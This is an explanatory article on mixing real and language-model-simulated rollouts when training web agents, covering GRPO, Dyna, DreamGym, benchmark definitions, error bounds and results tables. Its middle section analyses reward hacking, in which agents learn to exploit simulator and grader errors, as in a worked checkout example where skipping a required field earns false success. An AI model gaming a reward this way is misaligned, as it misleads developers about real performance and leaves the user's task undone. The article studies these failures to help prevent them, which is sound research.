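# Mixing real and simulated rollouts in web-agent training

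## What are real and simulated rollouts, and why combine them?

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser. It reads a page, takes an action such as clicking or typing text, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until it finishes its task or runs out of steps. Developers can improve such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. A rollout, or trajectory, is the record of one attempt, including the pages the agent saw and the actions it took. The pages in a real rollout come from a working website, while in a simulated rollout a second language model, the simulator, writes every page after the first.

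Real rollouts are accurate but slow, and an agent training on a live site may make a real purchase. Simulated rollouts are faster and harmless, but the simulator makes mistakes. Several research groups now use both, which raises questions about how much real data an agent needs, when in training it needs that data, and for what purpose.

### One shopping task, step by step

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces an artificial online shop built for training agents. In one example, a user asks for roughly this: black-and-blue sneakers that can cope with rain, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars.

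The agent needs the shop's pages in a form that a language model can read. Many agents use the accessibility tree, a compact outline of a page's code. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tree that lists each element as a number followed by its role (such as a link), its text and a few properties. If the "Add to Cart" button is number 1582, the agent presses it with the command "click 1582". Other commands type text, scroll, go back or switch tabs.

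The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible command on a given page, and training changes this rule. The agent issues a command, the browser executes it, and the site returns the next page. To buy the sneakers, the agent might search, open a product page from the list of results, choose a colour, look at the detailed description, and click "Buy".

An outcome reward is a single number for the whole rollout, given at the end, that depends on whether the agent completed the task. Zhou and colleagues' grader, for a task that involves placing an order, checks whether the order now exists. WebShop's grader gives partial credit. The sneaker request has four conditions: two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. A waterproof black-and-blue pair at 80 dollars with hard soles meets three of them and earns 0.75, but only a score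 of 1 counts as success.

### How a score changes the policy

Most of the methods in this field use policy gradients. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the update to a product of two quantities:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $s$ for the situation and $a$ for the action taken. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that would make this action more likely. $\Psi$ measures how well things went. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

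The raw reward is a poor choice for $\Psi$ because, with rewards of 0 and 1, no action ever receives a negative number. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline and use the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, points out that a baseline that does not depend on the action affects only the noise in the update, not its expected value.

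The probability of a rollout is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the website's probabilities for the pages that follow. The website's probabilities do not depend on the agent's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. The algorithm therefore needs only samples of what happened, not a description of how the website works. This lets a developer replace the website with a simulator without changing the update rule. However, the update raises the expected reward in whatever environment supplied the pages and scores, and it includes no check on whether that environment matches the real website.

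The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one, a considerable saving, since the critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, apply this to whole browsing trajectories. For attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ the advantage is

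$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and the algorithm applies it to the tokens the agent generated at every turn of that attempt. Four attempts at the sneaker task, with a reward of 1 for full success and 0 otherwise, might come out like this:

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys a pair that meets every condition | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Buys the right model in red | 0 | −0.58 |
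| 3 | Runs out of steps on the results page | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Buys a pair for 95 dollars | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training makes every action in attempt 1 more likely, including any pointless detour, and every action in attempt 2 less likely, including a good search. These errors average out over many groups because useful actions appear more often in successful attempts. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the rewards, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. Group-relative training therefore depends on tasks of medium difficulty and many repeated attempts. A typical training run by Yang and colleagues made 43,200 calls to the model that judged attempts.

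### A language model in place of the website

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state as text. Other papers call this an "experience model". Here, "simulator" always means a language model used this way. Given the sneaker page and the command "click 1582", the simulator writes a page with one pair in the cart, without sending a request to a real shop.

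Some simulators write the entire next page. This is wasteful for websites, since an accessibility tree can be thousands of tokens long while a typical action changes only a few elements. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains its simulator to describe the change in words, then has it apply that description to the current page. To create the training data, a large language model described what had changed between consecutive pages in a public dataset of recorded browsing. The simulator learned to produce those descriptions from only the earlier page and the action.

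*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system whose simulator receives the task instruction, the history of the attempt and similar past transitions from a store. A transition is one step, made up of a page, an action and the page that follows. The simulator generates reasoning, then predicts the next page and the reward. It represents pages as lists of elements rather than raw web code.

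In DynaWeb, a simulated rollout starts from a real first page. The simulator predicts each later page from the one before it, which after the first page is itself a prediction. A model then judges from this record whether the agent completed the task. The predictions may get worse as the agent reaches pages and actions unlike those in the simulator's training data (simulator drift). The agent may also gain reward through the simulator's errors without improving on real sites (simulator exploitation).

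### The Dyna loop

The idea of learning from real and model-generated experience together is much older than web agents. Richard Sutton described it in 1991 in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. In a companion paper Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, sets out the loop in eight steps:

1. Decide whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical.
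2. Pick a state. For a real experience, this is the current one.
3. Choose an action with the policy.
4. Take the action in the world, or feed it to the model, and obtain the next state and the reward.
5. If the experience was real, update the model with it.
6. Move the estimated value of the starting state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
7. Strengthen or weaken the tendency to take that action, according to whether the result beat the estimate.
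8. Return to step 1.

Steps 6 and 7 are identical for both kinds of experience. Step 5 uses only real experiences, to improve the model that will generate the hypothetical ones.

Sutton tested the loop on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. Without hypothetical steps, each early trip taught the program just one more step of the route, counting back from the goal. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, it had generally found the best route by its fourth trip. When Sutton then opened a shortcut in the maze, only one of three versions of Dyna found it, the one with a bonus for actions that it had not tried for a long time in the real maze. The models fitted to earlier experience contained no shortcut, so hypothetical practice could not reveal one. Similarly, a simulator fitted to last year's version of a shopping website cannot show an agent what has changed since.

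Dyna-style training now refers to any loop that alternates between collecting real experience, fitting a model to it and using the model to improve the policy. DynaWeb takes its name from Sutton's Dyna but does not update its simulator with new experience. It trains the simulator beforehand on recorded data, and the agent then trains without visiting the live web.

### What papers call "real"

The word covers several things, and the benchmarks in this field show the range.

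- WebShop is a sandbox: a purpose-built shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping requests.
- WebArena is a sandbox: working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, with 812 tasks.
- WebArena-Lite is a sandbox: 165 WebArena tasks that the developers of *VisualAgentBench* (2024) selected, after repairing 30 faulty grading conditions and removing tasks that span several sites.
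- WebVoyager is live: 643 tasks on 15 public websites, among them Amazon, Booking and Google Flights, which He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, compiled.

Papers use the word "simulated" differently. Yang and colleagues classify WebShop as "simulated web" and WebArena as "self-hosted web", while Ding and colleagues describe WebArena's sites as simulated. In all three sandboxes, though, ordinary software produces the pages, and a purchase in WebArena changes an actual database. A new attempt in WebArena by the current agent therefore counts as a real rollout here. WebArena is still easier than the open web, where Yang and colleagues had to deal with pop-ups, redirects, bot detection, blocking and network failures.

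The operator of a sandbox can also reset it. Zhou and colleagues supply scripts that return their sites to a fixed starting state. Chen and colleagues nevertheless class WebArena-Lite as not ready for reinforcement learning, because it lacks scalable data collection and resets. The obstacle is that such training is expensive, so their classification is too strong if it means that the training cannot work. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained agents on real rollouts in self-hosted sites, with success or failure as the only reward.

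Recorded demonstrations are real in a weaker sense. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person or another agent produced earlier on real pages, so it shows only what followed the demonstrator's actions. If the current agent would have clicked something else, the recording doesn't show what would have happened. Ding and colleagues mix such recordings with simulated rollouts and call the result a mixture of real and imagined experience.

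The grade can be real or simulated independently of the pages. WebArena grades an attempt with programs that inspect the state of the site afterward. Open-ended tasks on live sites usually need a person or a model to judge the record of the attempt, and the GPT-4V judge that He and colleagues tested agreed with human judges 85.3% of the time. Programs also make mistakes. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports that a human review of all 165 tasks raised measured success by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, or 9 to 14 tasks, across four configurations of GPT-5.5. In the four-attempt example, if the grader missed the single success, all four attempts would score zero and the agent would learn nothing from them.

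### Three jobs for real data

Real data can train the agent directly. In one variant of DreamGym, Chen and colleagues first train the agent in simulation and then continue with reinforcement learning in the real environment.

Real rollouts can also correct the simulator. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Sherry Yang, 2026) argues that agents should practise mostly in a learned model, and that the little real experience they collect should improve the model as well as the agent. The correction may apply to the predicted pages or only to the predicted rewards. For rewards, it is useful to have an anchor group, a set of attempts at one task that are graded by both the simulator and real execution. If the simulator passes two of four attempts to order sneakers and the shop's database shows one correct order, the difference measures the simulator's error on that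 task.

Real rollouts are also used for validation, to check whether an agent that does well in simulation also does well on actual sites. These rollouts have to stay out of training, or they stop being an independent test.

The real-data share is the fraction of training input that comes from real pages, and any figure for it needs a unit. Chen and colleagues count transitions, at roughly ten per trajectory, so their 5,000 real transitions amount to only about 500 trajectories. They list zero real data for agents trained wholly in simulation, but that count leaves out the recorded real transitions used to train the simulator. Real trajectories can also have more or less influence on training than their share of the batch suggests. If half the groups in a batch are real and every attempt in them fails, the real half contributes nothing to a group-relative update.

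### Why neither source is enough

Training only on real rollouts is expensive and can involve actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting an item on a real website. Sherry Yang finds problems with each of the usual alternatives. Agents that only imitate demonstrations often fail on unfamiliar tasks, learning from a fixed set of recordings is unstable, and hand-coded simulators differ from the world they copy.

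Learned simulators also differ from real websites. Chen and colleagues argue that this need not matter much, because experience can be useful for training without being perfectly realistic, if it is varied, informative and causally sound. The clearest evidence for caution comes from video games. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five Dyna-style agents, froze each agent's learned model, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. One agent's score fell from 20.8 to −11.6, another's fell from 18.7 to −21, and the other three also dropped. These were small image-based models with one training run per agent, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about language models that predict web pages.

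Lu and colleagues suggest that a model in a Dyna-style loop can be useful even if it is poor overall, as long as fresh real data keeps it accurate near what the agent is currently doing. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. Two of the five agents clearly got worse, a third showed a weaker effect, one did not get worse, and the last showed no steady pattern. Fresh data therefore explains only part of the difference between the loop and the frozen model, and the rest is unexplained.

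## How does an agent come to exploit a simulator's errors?

Training in a simulator reinforces any behavior that earned a high simulated score, even if the score was a mistake. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat and the simulator is rarely wrong.

### Three faults behind a false result

The simulator may predict the wrong page. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common measures of page quality detect the errors that matter. The test deleted either irrelevant content from a page or the one item the agent needed next. The page without the irrelevant content scored 0.80 on word overlap, while the page without the needed item scored 0.96 because most of its words remained. A GPT-4o judge also scored the page without the needed item higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.47. A predicted page can therefore match the real one almost word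 for word and still lead the agent to a different action.

A simulator can also describe the page correctly but assign the wrong reward. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a language model simulated a text-adventure game. When the agent tried dancing in a closet, the simulator replied that dancing was impossible there but raised the score by ten points in the same message. The agent took this as evidence that silly actions earn points and tried singing next. The false reward had changed its behaviour within a single attempt, before any training update. The paper presents this as an illustration and does not estimate how often it happens.

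Simulator drift makes both kinds of error more frequent as training changes what the agent does. The survey by Li and colleagues calls it "hallucination drift" or "coverage drift". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give evidence for it in *From Word to World*. They trained simulators mainly on attempts by GPT-4o, let various agents act inside a simulator, and replayed the same actions in the real environment. They then divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's ordinary success rate in the real environment. On WebShop the ratio was 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. They attribute the lower ratio to GPT-4o-mini's unusual actions.

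That explanation does not fit all of the WebShop results, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.82, well above the agent whose behaviour the simulator had learned from. A more controlled comparison in a text-based science environment supports it better. Replacing 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories in the simulator's training data with 1,000 from each of four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four.

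### An order with an empty field

For example, a real shop's checkout page might require a phone number and reload with an error message if a customer clicks "Place order" with the field empty. In the simulator's training data, people always filled in the field first, so the click always led to a confirmation page. The simulator therefore predicts a confirmation page even when the field is empty. A judge then reasons soundly from this false page and passes the attempt.

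Suppose the agent at first leaves the field empty in 5% of its attempts. Filling it in takes extra steps, and the agent sometimes makes mistakes in them. Say that 60% of the attempts that fill in the field succeed, both in the simulator and in the real shop, while 90% of the attempts that skip it succeed in the simulator and none succeed in the real shop. The table shows how group-relative training would proceed under these assumptions, with large groups and simulated rewards.

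| Attempts that skip the field | Simulated success | Real success | Average advantage of skipping | Average advantage of filling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.5% | 57% | +0.59 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 75% | 30% | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| 95% | 88.5% | 3% | +0.05 | −0.89 |

Skipping has a positive advantage in every row, so on average each update makes it more common. Simulated success rises by 27 percentage points while real success falls almost to zero. A developer who watched only the simulated score would think training was going well. If the rewards came from the real shop, skipping would start with an advantage of −1.15, and training would remove it.

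The shortcut has to occur before training can reinforce it. If each attempt has probability $p$ of containing it, at least one attempt in a group of $G$ will contain it with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, a formula that Gou and colleagues use for ordinary successes. They built a small game with 18 possible button sequences, only one of which earned a reward. In one training run that sequence never came up, and the agent learned nothing from the rewards. Likewise, a simulator error that the agent never triggers is harmless. But training runs are long, and an error that the agent triggers once in a thousand attempts will come up about 40 times in 40,000.

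The shortcut also has to score better than doing the task properly. If filling in the field succeeded 90% of the time too, the update would favour neither behaviour. Exploitation is therefore most likely on tasks the agent finds hard, where proper attempts often fail and reaching a false confirmation page scores higher.

### Selection favours optimistic errors

A simulator can be right on average and still mislead an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose ten plans each have a true success rate of 50%, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 65%, and with a hundred plans it will average about 75%, but the chosen plan will still succeed half the time.

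*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports this pattern in a seven-player strategy game. An agent proposed several moves, a language model predicted the board after each one, and the agent played the move with the best predicted board. When the model lacked information about what the other players would do, proposing more moves increased the predicted gain but not the realised gain.

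Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way over thousands of attempts. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that a powerful optimiser will inevitably find even tiny inaccuracies in a simulator, and *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned to exploit a simulated user. "Inevitably" is too strong, because the agent must first stumble on the error, but training clearly pushes agents towards exploiting such errors.

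Simulators contain optimistic errors that an agent can learn to exploit during training. Huang and colleagues ran a very small agent, Qwen3-0.6B, on 200 text-adventure tasks. It completed none of them in the real game and 85 in the simulator. They call this the "too easy simulator" problem, in which the simulator leaves out obstacles or writes something that looks like an ending. On WebShop, one of their simulators gave the larger Qwen3-8B a success rate of 27.5%, but when they replayed its actions in the actual shop, only 12% of tasks succeeded. Neither agent had trained in its simulator, so neither had yet learned to exploit these errors.

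Errors can also make a simulator too hard. In Li and colleagues' WebShop experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on 29% of tasks in the real shop and 17% in the simulator. Training on such errors would teach an agent to avoid actions that work, so it would perform below its ability, but its score would not be misleadingly high.

### A guarantee, and what it is worth

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when an update made in simulation must also help in the real environment. Let $\pi$ be the policy before the update and $\pi'$ the policy after it. Then

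$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\geq\; G \;-\; \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}V_{\max}\,\delta \;-\; 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right)$$

The left side is the real improvement. The right side is the simulated gain, minus a penalty for large policy changes, minus twice the model error. The symbols mean the following:

- $J$ is a policy's expected total reward in the real environment, with later rewards discounted.
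- $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, which is 10 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$.
- $G$ is the estimated gain in the simulator. It equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average simulated advantage of the new policy's actions, on the pages that the old policy visits.
- $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible total.
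- $\delta$ limits how far the update may shift the action probabilities on any page, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This limit is the "trust region".
- $\varepsilon_R$ is the simulator's largest reward error over all pages and actions.
- $\varepsilon_P$ is its largest error in predicting the next page, measured by total variation distance. This is 0 if the simulated and real probabilities agree and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

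The proof first bounds the error in the simulator's estimate of any single policy's value. A reward error can occur at every step, so $\varepsilon_R$ is multiplied by the horizon. A wrong page can also occur at every step, and each one can change the value of all the steps after it, so $\varepsilon_P$ is multiplied by the horizon squared. The model error counts twice for an improvement, because an improvement is the difference between two policies' values, and the simulator may underestimate the old policy and overestimate the new one.

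With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and both errors at 0.02, the reward part is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 and the page part is 2 × 0.9 × 0.02/0.01 = 3.6. The model error is their sum, 3.8, and doubling it gives 7.6. Chen and colleagues give a reward of 1 at the final step of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, so the simulated improvement cannot exceed 1. At best, the theorem therefore guarantees that the real reward will fall by no more than 6.6. This guarantee is uninformative because no update can make the real reward fall by more than 1.

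Some of this comes from slack in the proof, which allows a reward of 1 at every step and therefore a total of 10. If the total can never exceed 1 or fall below 0, the same derivation gives a model error of $(\varepsilon_R + \gamma\varepsilon_P)/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.38, which doubles to 0.76. This is much smaller but still too large for a typical web task. Discounting reduces the reward for success on the tenth step to $0.9^9$, about 0.39, so the simulated gain on a ten-step task cannot reach 0.76. For such a gain to exceed twice the model error, $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$ would both have to be below about 1% on every page.

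Simulated training can still work when the guarantee is empty. Agents trained in DreamGym improved on real benchmarks, but this theorem can't explain why.

### Why accuracy on recorded pages is not enough

Each error in the theorem is a maximum over pages and actions, so a single page and action can determine it. On the checkout page with the empty field, the simulator predicts a confirmation with probability 1, while the real shop always returns an error message. That makes $\varepsilon_P$ equal to 1, however good the simulator is elsewhere, and raises the page part of the model error from 3.6 to 180. The maximum doesn't reflect how often an error occurs or whether it matters, so a simulator with one rare fault like this gets the same $\varepsilon_P$ as one that is wrong about everything.

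Chen and colleagues write that both errors can be very small even with little training data, and that the theorem requires correct feedback and consistent transitions rather than strict fidelity. But their definition of $\varepsilon_P$ is stricter than that. If an action always leads to the same real page, and the simulator always produces that page with one harmless word changed, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value. Reducing pages to lists of elements removes some of these trivial differences, but no finite test can establish the maximum error over every page and action that an agent might reach.

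Developers usually measure average accuracy instead, which is the share of recorded transitions that the simulator predicts correctly. For the WebShop simulator of Li and colleagues, this was 79%. If its errors were independent, only about 9% of ten-step attempts would be free of them. Yet across seven agents, the replayed actions succeeded on average two-thirds as often as the agents did in the real shop, so most of the errors were evidently harmless. Average accuracy can also make a simulator look better than it is. In the checkout example, no recording contains a click with the field empty, so the simulator could score 100% and still have the fault.

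The simulator's average accuracy also depends on how the agent behaves. If attempts last ten steps, the checkout error affects 0.5% of steps when the agent skips the field in 5% of attempts, and 9.5% when it skips the field in 95%. The error becomes 19 times as frequent even though the simulator hasn't changed.

Huang and colleagues propose a measure that better reflects whether a simulator's errors affect an agent's decisions. They take the action that followed in the recording and compare how probable a fixed reference agent finds it after the real page and after the predicted page. A large difference means that the simulator has changed something relevant to the decision. Training a WebShop simulator to reduce this difference left its one-step accuracy almost unchanged, at 79.2% instead of 79.1%. But of the 29 tasks that Qwen3-8B could solve in the real shop, the number that also succeeded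 when replayed from the simulator rose from 10 to 14. A gain of four tasks from a single training run is weak evidence, though most of their other comparisons show a change in the same direction. The measure still relies on recorded actions, so it would not reveal the empty-field fault either.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* treats the problem as a two-player game. One player looks for the policy whose real and simulated values differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. This is the right objective because it covers behaviour that nobody has recorded, but measuring a new policy's real value requires real experience.

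### Can an imperfect simulator be safe?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a simulator can contain errors and still never rank a worse policy above a better one. It calls a real environment $T$ and a simulator $T'$ exploitable if the set of available policies contains two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

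Here $J_T$ and $J_{T'}$ are a policy's values in the real environment and in the simulator. The checkout example meets the definition because filling in the field has a higher value than skipping it in the real shop (60% versus 0%) but a lower value in the simulator (60% versus 90%). The definition concerns only how policies are ranked, so a simulator that overrated every policy by 20 percentage points would not be exploitable in this sense.

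The main result is that every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or unless either the simulator or the real environment gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes that the set of policies contains an "open subset", which means that for some policy in the set, every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities gives another policy in the set. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent sees the full state.

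The proof compares the directions in which the real and simulated values rise fastest as the policy changes. If these directions differ anywhere, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form an exploitable pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings must be identical. Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the result also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best one. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies. The same theorem covers two different reward functions in one environment, so it applies to a faulty judge as well as to faulty pages.

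The theorem does not strictly apply to web agents, so the result is less decisive for them than the title suggests. An open subset of policies requires the freedom to adjust the probabilities on each page separately. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible pages, so changing its probabilities on one page also changes them on others, and its policies do not fill an open subset. Web agents also rarely see the full state, since a shop's stock and session data are stored on its server.

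The argument about directions also applies to the parameters of a language model. Wherever the real and simulated scores rise fastest in different directions, some small change to the parameters improves the simulated score and harms the real one. But training follows the direction of fastest simulated improvement, and a small step that way harms the real score only if the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart. The theorem shows that there are pairs of policies in which the one with the higher simulated score has the lower real score, but it doesn't show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one.

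It also leaves open what happens with a finite set of policies, such as ten saved versions of an agent when a developer wants to pick the best one. A simulator may well rank those correctly. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between simulated and real rankings of agents on WebShop. But none of those agents had trained against the simulator, and an agent that has learned the simulator's faults is the one most likely to be misranked.

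Many of the reversals may also be too small to matter. The paper therefore defines a weaker condition, in which the real environment and the simulator must each prefer a different policy by more than some tolerance $\tau$. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a correct reward function, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no greater than

$$H = \frac{(1+\tau) + \sqrt{(1-\tau)^2 + 4\tau/\varepsilon_P}}{2}$$

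With a tolerance of 0.1 and a worst-case page error of 0.02, $H$ is about 2.8 steps. A horizon of ten steps would require a worst-case error of about 0.001. The paper constructs a two-state example that reaches the limit exactly, so no proof can guarantee a longer horizon for every environment. A particular website may allow a much longer horizon than that example, but a developer would have to test it to find out.

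### What real rollouts can add

A real rollout by the current agent covers the pages it reaches and the actions it now prefers, including those missing from any recording. In the checkout example, one real attempt with the field empty returns the error message missing from the simulator's training data, and gives a reward of 0 for behaviour the simulator had been rewarding.

A batch of real data collected before training starts may miss errors that training later makes common. If the agent skips the field in 5% of attempts at first, a single real rollout will probably not expose the fault. Once it skips the field in 95% of attempts, almost any real rollout will, but by then training has already damaged the policy.

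A small amount of real information can also help if it is supplied at the right step. Li and colleagues found that their simulator predicted search results worse than any other part of WebShop, because a query can return so many different products. When they started simulated rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o's replay ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. They report this for one agent in one shop, where a single kind of page caused most of the problems.

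Developers can also make an agent avoid transitions the simulator is uncertain about, or train several simulators and distrust the pages on which they disagree. However, simulators fitted to the same recordings may all predict the same false confirmation.

If the model that wrongly passes simulated attempts also grades the real ones, the agent can keep collecting false rewards on a real website. Correcting this requires grading the real rollouts independently, for example by checking whether the order exists in the shop's database.

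## Can simulated training replace real rollouts, or only precede them?

The theorem behind DreamGym cannot guarantee that simulated training helps agents on real pages, so the evidence must come from experiments. Chen and colleagues trained some agents entirely in simulation, and others first in simulation and then on about 5,000 real transitions. They tested both groups in the real environments and compared them with agents trained only on 80,000 real transitions.

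On WebShop, training in simulation alone came close to real training, and agents trained first in simulation and then on real rollouts usually beat both. On WebArena-Lite, simulation alone did better than real training, but the real training there was badly handicapped, and adding real rollouts after simulation made no measurable difference. Two other groups report that simulated training beat real training, but their simulators gave agents extra help or extra difficulty, which may matter more than having a language model write the replies.

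### How DreamGym produces a rollout

DreamGym's simulated pages are lists of elements, and a set of rules or a small fine-tuned model converts real pages into the same format. An agent trained on simulated pages can therefore read real ones.

Each simulated step works like this:

1. The agent reads the current list of elements and issues a command.
2. DreamGym encodes the page and the command as a vector and retrieves the most similar past transitions from a store, the replay buffer.
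3. The simulator, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, receives the page, the command, the retrieved transitions, the earlier steps and the task.
4. It writes out its reasoning about what the command should lead to, and then the next page and the reward. An invalid command leads to a failure page.

When the attempts are finished, GRPO or PPO updates the agent exactly as it would after real ones.

To train the simulator to reason, Chen and colleagues gave a stronger language model each recorded trajectory, along with the task and its outcome. For every step, that model generated an explanation of whether the action was good and what the next page should therefore contain. After a vague search query, for example, the explanation might be that the results should not include the target product. The simulator then learned to produce the explanation from the page, the action and the history, and the next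 page from the explanation. Without this reasoning step, success fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena-Lite.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the process with a task on a code-hosting site, where the agent must find the message that Jack attached to the first commit (saved code change) of April 2023. The simulator generates even the first page, which includes a badge reading "Total Commits" and a button labelled "Open Change Log". The agent clicks the badge. In its reasoning, the simulator describes the click as the intended action, which should lead to a successful page, so it generates a list of commits. The agent opens the first April entry and finds the message.

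On a real site, clicking a badge might have done nothing. The simulator also gave two entries in the list the same number, which makes the agent's second click ambiguous. More generally, the simulator, unlike a real website, receives the task as input, so it can make an attempt more likely to succeed by generating whichever page the task needs. Knowing the task also makes the simulator's predictions more relevant, and one example is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

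The replay buffer starts with recorded real transitions and grows as DreamGym adds simulated ones. Removing the buffer lowered success by 4.7 percentage points on WebShop and 3.6 on WebArena-Lite. The simulated transitions keep the stored examples close to what the agent currently does, but they can preserve the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator generates a false confirmation page for an order with an empty phone field, DreamGym may retrieve that transition the next time an agent leaves the field empty.

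### New tasks of the right difficulty

The same simulator also writes new tasks. DreamGym picks existing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent and asks for variations on them. It measures the value of a task $\tau$ by the variance of the rewards $r^i$ from $n$ attempts:

$$V_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r^i - \bar r)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, the variance equals $p(1-p)$. For eight attempts, it reaches its maximum of 0.25 with four successes, is about 0.11 with one, and is 0 with zero or eight. This measure suits group-relative training, where a group provides no learning signal if every attempt gets the same reward.

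High variance can also come from an inconsistent simulator. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which trains agents to use simulated software tools, notes that a simulator may return different results for the same action in different attempts, so the advantage partly reflects luck. To prevent this, it puts earlier tool calls and their results into the simulator's prompt, so that equivalent calls get the same result. DreamGym's variance measure cannot distinguish a task of medium difficulty from one that the simulator grades inconsistently.

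DreamGym discards malformed tasks and caps the proportion of generated tasks in each round so that training still includes the original tasks. The cap applies only to tasks; in simulated training, the simulator generates the pages even for the original tasks.

One of the main attractions of simulation is that it makes new tasks easy to generate. On a real site, someone has to check that a new task is possible, whereas a simulator can create whatever product or commit the task requires. But an agent may then practise tasks that it couldn't complete on any real site.

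### Simulation against 80,000 real transitions

The table gives success rates in percent for three small language models, each trained with two algorithms. "Two-stage" means simulated training followed by about 5,000 real transitions.

| Agent and algorithm | WebShop: real | WebShop: simulated | WebShop: two-stage | WebArena-Lite: real | WebArena-Lite: simulated | WebArena-Lite: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
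| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GRPO | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PPO | 59.9 | 60.5 | 66.0 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PPO | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

On WebShop, simulated training averaged 62.5% and real training 64.2%. Simulated training scored higher in two of the six comparisons and was never more than 6.1 points behind. Chen and colleagues describe the two as on par, which is fair for WebShop but too generous for ALFWorld, a text-based household game they also tested. There, simulated training trailed real training in all six comparisons, by 2.1 to 8.8 points.

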